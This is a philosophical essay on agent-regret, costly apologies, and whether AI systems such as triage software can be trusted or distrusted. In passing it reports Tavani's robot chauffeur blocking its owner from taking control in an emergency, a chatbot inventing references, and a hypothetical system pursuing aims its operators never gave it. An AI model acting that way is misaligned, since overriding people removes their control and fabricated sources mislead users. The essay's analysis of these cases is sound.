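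The philosopher David Enoch treats taking responsibility as a moral power. A person can use it to become responsible for something at the edge of her agency, much as she can create a duty by making a promise, and sometimes she has a duty to use it. In *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, Sussman cites Enoch's examples of parents who take responsibility for what their children did and citizens who take responsibility for their country's crimes. Enoch thinks such cases can call for something like an apology without any self-blame.

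Applied to machines, Enoch's view implies that when a language model prints "I take full responsibility", nobody owes the victim anything they didn't owe before, because the model lacks the power to take on responsibility. The people around it have that power. Wolf mentions the head of an agency who takes the blame for harm caused by the agency's practices, and a garage owner could do the same for harm caused by a camera.

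The argument also needs the nameless virtue to make people more careful in advance, because Anna has to decide whether to trust Carl before anything goes wrong, and the virtue shows itself afterwards. Wolf's own example suggests that the virtue and carefulness are only weakly connected. Her lucky driver feels none of the anguish that gives the other driver nightmares, yet he gets his brakes fixed and never neglects them again, so he becomes as safe a driver as the other man.

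### Someone to bear the weight

Another argument applies regardless of who would be more careful. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that something is missing when an AI system decides a prison sentence or refuses a patient cover for a life-saving treatment, even if human experts would have reached the same decision. The defendant and the patient are owed recognition respect, Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply as human moral agents. Giving them that respect requires someone to bear the moral weight of the decision by making it their own, knowing what it will mean for this particular life. A judge who merely reads out a prison sentence chosen by an AI system has not done this.

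Susienka applies this to relationships that already carry duties, such as those between doctors and patients or judges and defendants. She treats self-driving cars separately, partly because an emergency on the road often leaves no time for a person to take over. The loss she describes differs from a responsibility gap because it occurs even when nothing has gone wrong. She adds that it harms the people who hand over the decisions, because they gradually stop exercising their own moral judgement.

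Susienka's conclusion is plausible for the cases she chooses. A patient who learns that nobody at the insurer looked at her file has a complaint, even if a person would also have refused her. But her complaint is against the insurer, and it gives her no reason to think that the software predicts badly. She might sensibly use the same predictions to choose between treatments. Susienka has given a reason not to delegate some decisions to machines, which can hold even when the machine is entirely reliable.

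One of her supporting reasons is too strong. She says that probabilities give no information about an individual case, so a defendant judged by statistics gets only a report on people like him. But a patient learns something about her own prospects when her doctor says that nine in ten people with her condition recover. The defendant has a better complaint if nobody asked about his particular circumstances, as with Buechner's borrower.

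As a compromise, a judge could review the machine's recommendation and endorse it only if she agrees, but Susienka doubts that this would be enough, because reviewers feel pressure to go along with the machine. She quotes Karen Yeung's warning that they may become "moral crumple zones", people who mainly absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. To bear any moral responsibility, a reviewer therefore needs enough time to study the case and the freedom to reject the recommendation.

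### What a lack of regret is evidence of

If agent-regret is irrational, lacking it could hardly count against a machine. Williams thought only an "insane concept of rationality" would exclude such feelings. Sussman is less sure. He points out how odd it is that Williams's driver should blame himself when nobody else with the same beliefs should blame him.

Sussman shows how someone could explain our expectations of Larry without assuming that agent-regret is rational. Larry badly wants to believe that he was faultless, so he should take seriously the possibility that he wasn't. Withholding an apology he owed would be worse than making an unnecessary one. The parents may also need someone to blame for a while, and arguing with them would be cruel. On this account, agent-regret could be irrational and still be a sign of humility and kindness, and a driver without it would more probably be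 complacent or arrogant than perfectly rational.

This explains the doubt about the bland driver well, and it weakens the argument about machines. We doubt him because we know what usually accompanies blandness in people. We have no comparable experience of tyre cameras, and even the most accurate one would go on to the next photograph just as quickly. Engineers could also reproduce the useful part of Larry's humility by programming the system to treat every burst tyre as possible evidence of its own error and send the photograph to a mechanic.

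Sussman concludes that agent-regret is rational because bad luck made Larry and the child's family enemies. As the lorry came towards her, the child would have been entitled to stop it by force, even if that meant killing Larry. Afterwards, Larry and the family need to acknowledge together that they are no longer enemies. They have no ritual for this, so they use the one for wrongdoing. Larry asks for forgiveness and expects the parents to reply that there is nothing to forgive.

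If agent-regret serves to acknowledge a moral relationship that an emergency has interrupted, it serves no purpose in a machine. A pedestrian may smash a runaway delivery robot to protect herself, but she had no moral relationship with it for the emergency to interrupt. She may have one with its owner, who could then have something to acknowledge.

Agent-regret may also show less about a person's care for others than the argument assumes. Wojtowicz, in *The Purity of Agent-Regret*, argues that people can regret having done something without regretting the result. He imagines a rifleman in a firing squad who believes that the convict deserves to die but regrets being the one who killed him. Firing squads often load one gun with a blank, and Wojtowicz thinks this makes sense only if the riflemen might be troubled by their own part in the killing. Another of his characters accidentally runs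 over a man he has long wished dead. He regrets killing the man but is still glad of the death.

Wojtowicz defends this kind of regret against the objection that it is narcissistic, arguing that caring about one's own role is wrong only if it crowds out something else one ought to care about, such as the dead child. That is a fair defence of the emotion, but Anna wants Carl to care whether people get hurt. The driver who hated his victim feels agent-regret without that care, and a bystander can grieve for a child without feeling agent-regret. In most people care and agent-regret go together, so agent-regret is still decent evidence that a person cares.

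A machine can be careful without being able to feel regret. A garage could set its camera to reject any tyre that it doesn't rate as almost certainly safe, have a mechanic recheck a sample every week, and withdraw the camera if it made too many mistakes. These measures would protect cyclists without making the camera sorry. Anna therefore can't tell from the camera's coldness whether it is careless, although coldness in Carl would be evidence that he was.

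But design protects people only from the dangers that somebody thought of, and a person who dreads hurting anyone may also notice others. Carl may see that a child seat is loose while he is checking the tyres. Only evidence about how a system behaves can show whether it is similarly cautious outside its specification. Without such evidence, Anna has reason to withhold trust. If she finds that the system is careless, she has reason to think badly of it whether or not it can feel regret.

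### Guilt as a commitment

Guilt can also make a person's promises believable. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor 2018) reports the economist Robert Frank's argument that moral emotions such as guilt evolved as honest signals of an intention to cooperate. Someone who will feel wretched after cheating has a reason not to cheat even when nobody would catch her. If other people can see this about her, they can safely do business with her. Guilt then works as a commitment device, which ties a person to a course of action she might later be tempted to abandon.

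Remorse is a stronger signal when the suffering is visible. The forum essay *Guilt* describes an attorney, Mr Dewey, who whips himself in public to prove his remorse. A dishonest rival who wanted to copy him would have to whip herself after every swindle, so she would do better to stop swindling.

Rosenstock and O'Connor studied this idea with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. In their main simulations, each round has a 95 per cent chance of being followed by another, so a game lasts 20 rounds on average, and players make the wrong move by accident one per cent of the time. A single accidental defection permanently ends cooperation between players who never forgive. Guilt-prone players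 avoid this by apologising when they defect and forgiving others who apologise. Fakers also apologise, but they keep defecting.

A simplified version of the game shows why the cost of an apology matters. Suppose Carl buys parts from a supplier, Fay, and she defects by accident. Carl will never cooperate with her again unless she apologises, but he accepts every apology. Assume that there will be a next round and that nobody makes any more mistakes. Fay can then expect 20 more rounds, and she has three main options:

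| What Fay does | Her expected points if apologies are free | Her expected points if each apology costs 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never apologises, so both defect | 20 | 20 |
| Apologises once, then cooperates | 40 | 37.5 |
| Apologises before every round and keeps defecting | 60 | 10 |

When apologising loses Fay no points, she does best by apologising and cheating forever. Carl gets nothing in those rounds, so he would be better off ignoring her apologies and collecting 1 point a round. But then an honest supplier who made one mistake could not win him back either, and both would get 1 point a round instead of 2.

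When an apology deducts 2.5 points from Fay's score, she does best by being honest. The deduction is the same for honest and dishonest suppliers. One honest apology restores cooperation for 20 rounds, each worth 1 point more to Fay than mutual defection. A fake apology lets her exploit Carl for only one round, which earns her 2 points more than defecting openly, less than the 2.5 she loses by apologizing.

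An apology has to take between 2 and 20 points from an honest supplier. If it takes *c* points, honesty is worth 40 − *c* and faking is worth 60 − 20*c*, so faking is better whenever *c* is below about 1.05. Between 1.05 and 2, Fay does best by being honest, but a supplier who was going to cheat anyway would still gain by faking. Above 20, even an honest supplier would not give up the points.

Apologies that require no sacrifice can also work if they are hard to fake. Suppose Carl detects one in ten of Fay's fake apologies and then refuses to cooperate with her again. Her expected score from faking drops from 60 to about 32, less than the 40 she would get by being honest.

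Rosenstock and O'Connor found the same trade-off when they simulated populations of players. When fake apologies succeeded 95 per cent of the time, guilt-proneness was most likely to evolve if a player lost 0.4 points for apologising. At 90 per cent, the best deduction was 0.2 points. At lower success rates, a deduction only hurt the honest players. These deductions are smaller than in Fay's case partly because a faker in the simulations is likely to be disbelieved eventually.

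O'Connor (2016) points out in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution* that emotions are not themselves behaviours. The agents in the model feel nothing, and "guilt-prone" is just the name of a strategy, which a machine could follow. The model therefore supports the claim that an apology is worth believing if the apologiser gives something up to make it or if it is hard to fake, which is a narrower claim than Frank's.

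### Apologies that cost nothing

A language model loses nothing by apologising, however often it does so, and it can write equally contrite sentences whether or not anything has changed. If a chatbot apologises for inventing a reference, the user should give the apology no weight in deciding whether to believe the next reference.

The same point applies to experiments on AI apologies. If people trust a system more after it apologises, that shows the words affect them, which is what a faker relies on. To find out whether the system deserved the extra trust, the experimenters would also have to check whether it made fewer mistakes afterwards.

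Engineers could try to build in a penalty that the machine itself incurs when it apologizes. Rosenstock and O'Connor mention work by Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues in which guilt causes self-punishment when a player's partner is also prone to guilt. But a penalty inside a piece of software reassures outsiders only if they can verify that it changes what the software does. A deposit would be simpler. An artificial agent that makes deals for its owner could put down money that the other side keeps if the agent breaks the deal. The deposit could partly substitute for guilt, although the owner would have the reason to behave well, rather than the agent, because the money would be the owner's.

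A company can also make a costly apology on behalf of its system by refunding customers, withdrawing the product or publishing an honest account of what went wrong. A firm that has fixed the problem may pay these costs once and keep its customers for years, while one that hasn't will have to pay them again after the next failure. Customers who regain trust for this reason are trusting the company rather than the system.

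Unlike Fay, a machine can be tested before anyone relies on it again. Carl wants her apology to involve a sacrifice because he can't see whether she will cheat next time. A garage that updates its camera can show the new version the photograph of the cracked tyre that the old version passed. Success on one photograph would prove little, since the engineers may have fixed only that case, but the garage can repeat the test with hundreds of cracked tyres that the engineers never saw. Anna would learn more from the results about whether to rely on the camera than from any apology. The results would not help the cyclist's family, however. On Sussman's account, the family needs an apology from someone with whom they can restore a moral relationship, and that would have to be a person from the garage.

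## When distrust is rational and whether a machine can be its object

If a garage tested its camera on hundreds of cracked tyres and the camera missed many of them, Anna would have an excellent reason not to rely on it, but it is less clear that she would have a reason to distrust it. Philosophers disagree about what makes distrust rational. It might be doubts about competence or motives, an expectation that someone will break a commitment, or the discovery that nobody will answer for mistakes.

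Much of the argument about trusting machines concerns medicine. Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses software that assigns each new patient a priority from 1 (treat at once) to 5 (can wait), based on symptoms, blood pressure and medical notes. Grace comes in with nausea and an aching jaw. She is having a heart attack, but the software gives her a 4. Could she rationally have distrusted the software beforehand, and if so, would its inability to think of itself as responsible have been part of the reason?

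### Doubts about competence

Suppose the hospital's records show that the software often underrates heart attacks in patients who have no chest pain. Anyone who knew this would have good reason to doubt its competence with patients like Grace. We can doubt someone's competence and still think well of them in other respects. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, imagines a friend who promises to climb Everest with him and means it, but is nowhere near fit enough.

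The program's lack of a first-person standpoint makes no difference here, because a program that could think "I am responsible for Grace" would miss the same heart attacks if it weighed her symptoms the same way.

Luck can hide incompetence, though. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, count an agent as reliable at a task only if it tends to succeed and would succeed in relevant situations that haven't come up. If a second hospital ran the same software for a year, and every heart attack patient there happened to have chest pain, the software would have a spotless record but be no more reliable than it was in Grace's hospital.

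Doubts about competence can't settle whether a machine is a proper object of distrust, because people have the same doubts about ladders. Anna's judgement that Carl was a bad inspector amounted to distrust because he had taken on the job of inspecting tyres, whereas a ladder hasn't taken on any job.

### Doubts about motive

Baier requires goodwill from the trusted person, and Karen Jones adds that this person must be "directly and favorably moved by the thought that you are counting on her" (quoted in Hatherley, *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*). On these accounts, the natural reason to distrust someone is a suspicion that the person doesn't care about you or wishes you harm.

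Jones's condition seems to require a first-person standpoint. The thought that Grace is counting on her can move a triage nurse only if the nurse can think of herself as the one Grace is counting on. If the software can't think of itself that way, Grace can't trust it in Jones's sense.

It doesn't follow that she should distrust it. Ryan borrows an example from Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him while the threat lasts, but they have reason to distrust him, because he would probably behave worse if it went away. Triage software has no contempt for patients that fear is keeping in check. Hatherley thinks AI systems have no motivation at all, in which case optimism and pessimism about their goodwill are equally out of place. (A system that pursued aims its operators hadn't given it would be a harder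 case. Ryan limits his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and the triage software is one of those.)

Often someone involved with an AI system has motives worth doubting. Suppose the hospital pays a fine whenever a patient with a priority of 1 or 2 waits more than ten minutes, so its managers ask the vendor to make the software assign 1s and 2s sparingly. Grace now has a serious reason to doubt the goodwill of the managers, rather than the software.

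### An expected failure to meet a commitment

Hawley explains both trust and distrust in terms of a person's commitments rather than her motives. On this account, to distrust someone is to believe that she has a commitment but not rely on her to meet it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates the account with a colleague who reliably brings too much lunch to work. Someone might come to count on the leftovers, but the colleague never committed to providing any, so she betrays no one if she is hungry one day and eats everything. It would be just as silly to distrust her because she might eat everything.

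On Hawley's account, therefore, trust and distrust are both inappropriate in the many cases where there is no commitment. She thought this was true of inanimate objects. In a passage quoted in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative* (Donati, 2024), she contrasts a person who carelessly breaks a precious vase with a shelf that collapses under it. The owner can demand an apology only from the person.

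Whether we can distrust triage software as we would a person, or only find it unreliable as we would a shelf, depends on what it takes to have a commitment. A nurse acquires one by accepting the job. If having a commitment requires understanding that a task is one's own, and Buechner is right that software can't understand this because it has no self, then the software has no commitment to break. It would then be a mistake to distrust the software as well as to trust it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to argue that we should distrust software because it has no self.

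The hospital, by contrast, has committed itself to treating the sickest patients first, so Grace can distrust it if she expects it to fail to do so. However, Bennett (2023) reports in *Trusting groups* that Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups. Someone who shares that doubt can still ask about the commitments of particular doctors and managers.

### Nobody to answer for mistakes

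Some accounts of trust require the trusted party to be a suitable target for blame. Hatherley thinks it would be misguided to blame an AI system for a wrong diagnosis that killed a patient, and that people would look instead to the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. But a thermometer can't answer for a false reading either, and nobody distrusts thermometers for that reason. So an AI system's inability to answer for its mistakes isn't enough to justify distrusting it.

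It becomes a better reason when nobody else will answer for the outcome either. Suppose the vendor's contract disclaims all liability, the hospital refers complaints to the vendor, and the nurses say they have to follow the score. The people who could improve the software then have little to lose when it fails, and Grace has nobody to ask why she waited three hours. She has good reason to think badly of the whole arrangement.

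But suppose the hospital appoints a consultant to review the scores and answer for them. Much of the reason for distrust disappears, although the software is unchanged. This suggests the distrust was really directed at the hospital. De Proost and Pozzi (2024) also focus on institutions in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, and discuss how to repair what they call institutional distrustworthiness.

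### When a machine does the distrusting

The triage software also assesses patients, and its assessments can lead staff to distrust people who have done nothing to deserve it.

This also happens without machines. In *Circumstance, Answerability and Luck*, Radoilska (2020) adapts an example from Alisa Bierria. After a natural disaster, two news reports carry nearly identical photographs of someone wading through chest-deep water. One caption says a local resident has found food in a shop, while the other says a young man has looted a shop. The person described as finding food is light-skinned and the person described as looting is dark-skinned, and neither report explains its choice of words.

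Radoilska calls this deep circumstantial luck. Ordinary circumstantial luck might be a single hard test that another person happens to escape. The young man's bad luck recurs in many situations because it affects how other people describe whatever he does. He knows that someone could easily accuse him, even on days when nobody does.

His luck also reverses the allowance people usually make for difficult situations. Hartman observes that people who do wrong in difficult situations generally get less blame than those who do wrong in easy ones. Radoilska points out that the young man is in the harder situation but is judged more harshly.

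Radoilska thinks the attitude the young man faces is distrust rather than blame. Someone who faces blame can often make up for what he did and start again. Distrust is more diffuse, and there may be no standard he could meet to end it. Protesting may not help either. Radoilska compares his position to Rae Langton's example of an actor who shouts "Fire!" during a play because the theatre really is burning, and the audience applauds. When people like the young man complain, their listeners may hear only aggression.

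Something similar could happen in Grace's hospital. Suppose Hugh and Ivan arrive with the same severe pain, and each asks for the strong painkiller that worked last time. Staff write in Hugh's notes that he knows which drug helps him, and in Ivan's that he is "drug-seeking". The software uses the notes and gives Ivan a lower priority. When he objects, a nurse records that he was aggressive, and the software gives him an even lower priority on his next visit.

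On the accounts of Baier, Jones and Hawley, the software probably doesn't distrust Ivan, because it makes predictions and has no view about what he owes anyone. But nurses who act on its score treat him as someone whose word can't be trusted, perhaps without having formed that opinion themselves.

This makes it harder for Ivan to defend himself. Radoilska argues that describing someone as a looter is itself an action, and that whoever does it can be called to answer for it. Ivan could ask a nurse why she wrote "drug-seeking", but he can't ask the software why it gave those words so much weight, and the nurse on duty can say that she only followed the score. If other hospitals use the same software and share his notes, he will meet the same suspicion there.

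In another respect the software is easier to correct than a nurse, because the hospital can swap the two men's notes and see whether their scores change places. The result would also help staff decide whether distrusting Ivan was rational. His notes are some evidence, and a nurse with nothing else to go on might reasonably be wary of him. But once she knows that staff describe some patients more suspiciously than others, she can't reasonably take the notes at face value.

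Dorsch and Deroy discuss a real system that raises a similar problem, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses hundreds of pieces of data to score telephone calls alleging mistreatment of a child, and the score is meant to predict whether child welfare services will be involved in the long term. Parents in custody disputes sometimes report each other repeatedly. Human screeners can consider a caller's possible motives, but the tool has no access to them. If repeated calls raise a family's score, a mother with a vindictive ex-husband could look dangerous because of what he did. Below a certain score a screener decides whether to investigate, but above it an investigation is mandatory, so the screener can't protect her from this kind of bad luck when her score is highest.

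### The case for mere reliance

Ryan thinks asking whether to trust a machine is a mistake. He was responding to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had made "trustworthy AI" the aim of its ethics guidelines and included the technology itself among the things people should be able to trust.

Ryan accepts that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to its failures. But he argues that a system can't betray anyone, or act from goodwill or from a commitment to the person who depends on it. That leaves the risk-assessment view of trust, which he calls the rational account. He cites Nickel and colleagues for the point that trust on this account is simply prediction.

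Ryan thinks the rational account describes reliance, not trust. On that account, the women in Potter's example can trust their sexist employer because his record is good. The account also doesn't easily explain amnesties and peace treaties, where people trust others who have let them down before. Ryan adopts Onora O'Neill's observation that competent people with the same evidence should agree about whether someone is reliable, but needn't agree about whether to trust them.

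Ryan also discusses Tavani's story about a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital quickly, but Johnny refuses to go through a red light and stops Tavani from taking over. Tavani feels let down but admits it would be unfair to say Johnny betrayed him, because the software left Johnny no alternative. Ryan concludes that Tavani's trust was misplaced.

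Distrust would be misplaced for the same reason as trust, because a thing that can't betray anyone can't be suspected of planning to. Following Jones, Ryan places reliance between trust and distrust.

Hatherley reaches a similar conclusion about medicine. He imagines a burglar who relies on a homeowner to leave her house at nine on Monday, as she always does. The burglar doesn't trust her to leave, and she would owe him nothing if she stayed at home. Hatherley thinks patients can likewise rely on medical AI but not trust it. He worries that if AI systems become better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors will be obliged to defer to them, and important decisions about patients will then depend on something the patients can't trust.

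That worry may be exaggerated. Grace can trust a doctor to choose good software and to notice when its answer makes no sense, much as she trusts him to choose a good blood test. But her trust would be empty if he approved every score without checking it.

Dorsch and Deroy hold that trusting someone involves expecting them to do the right thing for the right reasons, and that no present AI system can recognise those reasons. They think people don't need morally trustworthy AI anyway, because reliable systems that communicate how reliable they are are enough. They cite evidence that giving people reliability scores helps them judge how much to depend on a system.

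One score they mention is the F1 score. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients who arrive in a week need urgent care. The software marks 120 as urgent, and 80 of those really are. Its precision is 80/120, or about 0.67, and its recall, the share of urgent patients it finds, is 80/100, or 0.8. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.73

This would help a nurse more than a vendor's promise that the software was excellent. But she could not learn from it that most of the 20 urgent patients the software missed had no chest pain. It also gives a missed heart attack and a false alarm the same weight. Communicated reliability would be enough for Grace only if the hospital published separate figures for patients like her.

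Dorsch and Deroy limit their proposal to systems trained on data with known right answers. Doctors can establish afterwards whether Grace had a heart attack, but they would find it much harder to establish whether Ivan was "drug-seeking". If the only evidence is what earlier staff wrote about him, a high reliability score would show only that the software's output matches those notes.

### Is trustworthy AI a sensible goal?

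Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, agree that trustworthy AI is the wrong goal, and argue that the reason depends on what one means by trust. If trust requires the trusted party to care about other people, or to become more trusting in return, the goal is incoherent, because present AI systems lack these social capacities.

The philosopher Thi Nguyen has proposed a less demanding concept of trust, as an unquestioning attitude. A climber who trusts her rope stops thinking about it and concentrates on climbing. People can take this attitude toward software, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs think it would be irresponsible to make it the goal. Somebody has to keep asking what an AI system is doing, especially if it sorts people into categories.

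Their objection is convincing for the hospital's managers but less so for Grace, who is in no condition to audit anything. Rathkopf and Heinrichs allow for this difference. They would like regulators to do their job so that most people can ignore AI regulation. But that is trust in the people and rules around the technology. They compare confusing it with trust in the technology itself to assuming that trusting a prison system is the same as trusting a prisoner.

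Rathkopf and Heinrichs also doubt that measured reliability is all that matters, because image classifiers can make errors that no person would make, which they call strange error. In a famous example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda in a way that people could hardly see, and a classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. The possibility of such errors complicates cases where it seems obvious that one should believe an AI system, such as when an oncologist is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, the system is right in 990, and the two disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy.

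The panda error came from a deliberate attack, so it doesn't show how often strange errors occur in an ordinary waiting room, but it does give staff a reason to keep checking a system with a good record. A nurse who watches for the mistakes a tired colleague might make won't expect the software to give an unconscious man a triage score of 5. This is a further doubt about the software's competence, separate from whether it could regard the mistake as its own.

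### Obligations without a mind

Other philosophers think machines really can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, argue that accounts of trustworthiness based on goodwill or good character are too centred on humans. People sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and the answer doesn't seem to depend on whether the car has a will.

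Simion and Kelp think Hawley's account is more promising but still inadequate. One could say that a cancer-diagnosis system's commitments come from how its designers meant it to work. But if the designers forgot to make it recognise the simplest tumours, it would meet all its commitments and still be a terrible diagnostic system. Hawley could reply that people also acquire commitments from their roles. Simion and Kelp answer that if a machine's commitments come from design, its role could only give it commitments if the role itself had a design, and there is no design for cancer-diagnosis systems in general.

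They also object that, on Hawley's account, one can be trustworthy by avoiding commitments. A self-driving car that never accepted a destination would break no commitments, but nobody would call it trustworthy.

On their own account, being trustworthy means having a strong disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and a machine's obligations come from its functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept earlier hearts in existence, and a heart that can't do it is malfunctioning. A machine can get functions from its designers' intentions and from a history of useful performance. The account allows for degrees of trustworthiness, and which obligations matter depends on the context. In Donati's example, a credit-scoring system may have to explain its decisions, while a diagnostic system may not have to if patients couldn't use the explanation.

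On Simion and Kelp's account, the triage software would be untrustworthy if it was only weakly disposed to put urgent patients first. Grace could distrust it, and she would be right because it misses heart attacks. Its lack of a first-person standpoint wouldn't count against it, because their account doesn't require it to have any particular psychology. So the account allows for distrust of machines but doesn't support the claim that lacking a self is a reason for it.

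A machine can fulfil its function and still be bad for the people who depend on it, which is a difficulty for the account. If the managers bought the software to keep the number of urgent cases down, it may do that very well, but Grace still should not trust it. The account could be repaired by deriving the software's obligations from what triage is supposed to achieve, regardless of what the buyers or designers intended.

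*Beyond the algorithm* (Song, Savulescu and Dunn, 2026) reports an objection that is harder to meet. J. Adam Carter doubts that something without consciousness or intentions can have obligations as people do. Functioning badly does seem different from wronging someone. A heart that beats irregularly falls short of a standard for hearts, but it doesn't owe its owner a regular beat, and she can't resent it. If trust involves thinking that the other party owes you something, then Simion and Kelp have explained what makes a machine good of its kind without showing that it is an appropriate object of trust.

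Their defenders might say that this just insists on the human standard again. *Medical AI* (2024) argues against Hatherley that at least one account of trust between agents allows medical AI to be trustworthy. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* contains the related complaint that critics such as Ryan apply expectations from human relationships to machines without justification. The complaint is fair about the word "trust", which people can use more loosely if they like. But the narrower use distinguishes those who can owe Grace an apology from those who can't, and a looser use would need another way to make that distinction.

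### Recent attempts at a middle position

Donati, whose paper was accepted in January 2025, thinks that both sides leave out the moral aspect of people's dealings with machines. She places autonomous systems somewhere between people and inanimate objects. If a shelf collapses, its owner loses some books, but a self-driving car may have to act when someone will die whatever it does. She anticipates the objection that a landmine also kills people without deserving a special kind of trust, and answers that an autonomous weapon assesses the situation and decides whether to attack.

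The triage software does something more like judging than a shelf does, but this mainly shows that the hospital needs to take more care with it. High stakes and complicated decisions don't by themselves show that the software owes Grace anything, so they don't settle whether she could distrust it.

Song and colleagues also criticise both sides. They object that the reliance-only view makes justified trust between people and AI unattainable, which they consider a serious problem in fields such as medicine. That isn't a strong objection, because an inconvenient conclusion can still be true. Their argument that most accounts focus too narrowly on the algorithm is more persuasive. On their network account, trustworthiness belongs to an AI system broadly understood to include the technology, its developers, the professionals who use it and the surrounding legal and social institutions.

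Their approach ranks the qualities that matter and sets a minimum for each. They prefer this to adding up weighted scores, which would let excellent software make up for a dishonest developer. People with different concepts of trust can also use the framework. Someone who thinks trust requires goodwill can call the software merely reliable and the network as a whole trustworthy.

The network account explains why people can sensibly distrust "the triage system" when the software works well but nobody will answer for it. The account is less helpful after something goes wrong, because Grace will want to know which part of the network failed her.

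### Who let Grace down?

Suppose everyone now accepts that the software misses heart attacks in patients without chest pain. Philosophers on both sides can advise the hospital to stop using it for such patients, but they give different accounts of what has gone wrong:

| Account | What is wrong with the software | Who, if anyone, has betrayed Grace |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan | It is unreliable | Its developers or users, if they failed to take adequate precautions |
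| Hawley | It is unreliable, and it can't be distrusted unless it has commitments | Anyone who broke a commitment to her |
| Simion and Kelp | It is untrustworthy, because it is weakly disposed to fulfil its obligations | The software has failed in an obligation of its own, whether or not anyone else has |
| Song and colleagues | It falls short as one part of a larger network | Whichever people or institutions in the network failed her |

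The difference matters most if nobody was careless. Suppose the developers tested the software thoroughly, the hospital monitored it properly, and no reasonable person would have found the flaw. On Ryan's view, Grace has been unlucky and may be bitterly disappointed, but nobody has betrayed her. On Simion and Kelp's view, untrustworthy software has still failed her. It is hard to see how that extra judgment would help her, since she can't get an explanation or an apology from the software.

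Suppose a cardiologist warned the managers about the flaw in March, and they ignored her because replacing the software would be expensive. Grace's complaint is then against the managers, and fixing the software afterwards won't resolve it. If they tell Grace that the algorithm let her down, they are blaming something that can't be held responsible for what they did. Ryan fears that talk of trustworthy AI will encourage people to shift blame in this way.

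Luck affects the harm in this case more clearly than it affects the betrayal. Suppose another hospital ignored the same warning, and Kate, who had the same symptoms as Grace, also got a 4. A nurse who happened to be passing noticed that Kate looked grey and called a doctor, and Kate, unlike Grace, recovered fully. The managers of Kate's hospital still broke the same commitment to her, and she would be entitled to distrust them if she found out about the warning.

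## Who is responsible when an AI system's outcome depends on luck

Grace's complaint was against her hospital's managers, who had ignored a warning about the triage software. Her case supports the view that trust in a machine is really trust in the people behind it, because they, unlike the software, can owe a patient something. But those managers were at fault. When a machine does harm through bad luck and nobody was careless, it is less clear that the people behind it are responsible for anything. If they aren't, someone who trusted them has nobody to hold to account.

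### Two firms and one death

Suppose two firms, Larch and Maple, build driverless delivery vans and run them in different towns. Both test their vans for two years against the same list of hazards, as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably ask. Both firms' software has the same flaw. When someone carries a large mirror across the road, the cameras pick up the reflection of an empty street and the van doesn't brake. Nobody at either firm thought of mirrors, and no sensible tester would have. One morning a Larch van kills Nina as she carries a wardrobe mirror across a street. In Maple's town, nobody happens to cross the road with a mirror.

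Nina's husband, Oscar, wants to know who is responsible. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap" for autonomous machines in 2004, gave a reason to think that nobody is. As Goetze explains in *Mind the Gap* (2022), people usually blame someone for a harm only if she had some control over whether it happened and knew, or should have known, that her actions could lead to it. Matthias argued that the makers of learning machines can fail both conditions. The machine does much of its own programming, so people often lose control of it well before anyone uses it. And because the results of training are so opaque, the developers may be unable to predict how the machine will respond to a particular situation.

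Neither condition seems to hold at Larch. Nobody at the firm was steering the van, and nobody knew or should have known about mirrors. Oscar could blame the van itself, but Goetze compares this to Xerxes whipping the sea for bad weather. So there seems to be a responsibility gap.

Maple's engineers had no more control or foresight than Larch's, but Maple faces no responsibility gap because its vans haven't killed anyone. Whether a gap opens therefore depends on luck. Goetze points out that praise and blame have the same conditions, so if Larch isn't to blame for Nina's death, Maple deserves no praise for its spotless record. A firm that advertises such a record and then pleads bad luck after an accident applies different standards to praise and blame.

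*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, describes two problems that are more ordinary than a responsibility gap. Someone who treads in chewing gum may never find out who dropped it. And when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, so many people had contributed that it was hard to work out each one's share of the responsibility. For example, a crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, and a colleague hadn't checked them. In both cases, unlike in a gap, somebody was responsible. Investigations may show that many AI accidents are like the ferry disaster, and Larch's differs only because the example rules out fault.

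### Does the gap exist, and does it matter?

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* denies that a lack of control creates a responsibility gap. Its main example is a driver who knows that he has epilepsy and that a seizure at the wheel could hurt someone. He drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He has no control over the car at that moment, but he is still responsible because he knowingly took the risk. By the same reasoning, the owner of a self-driving car is responsible for the kinds of accident that everyone knows such cars can have.

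This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that responsibility requires control at the time of the accident. But the argument is persuasive partly because the driver with epilepsy arguably took a risk he shouldn't have taken. Everyone who drives knows that cars sometimes kill people, so if knowingly taking a risk were enough to make someone responsible, Williams's faultless lorry driver would be responsible too. The chapter defines a morally responsible person as a proper candidate for praise or punishment, and few people would want to punish the lorry driver.

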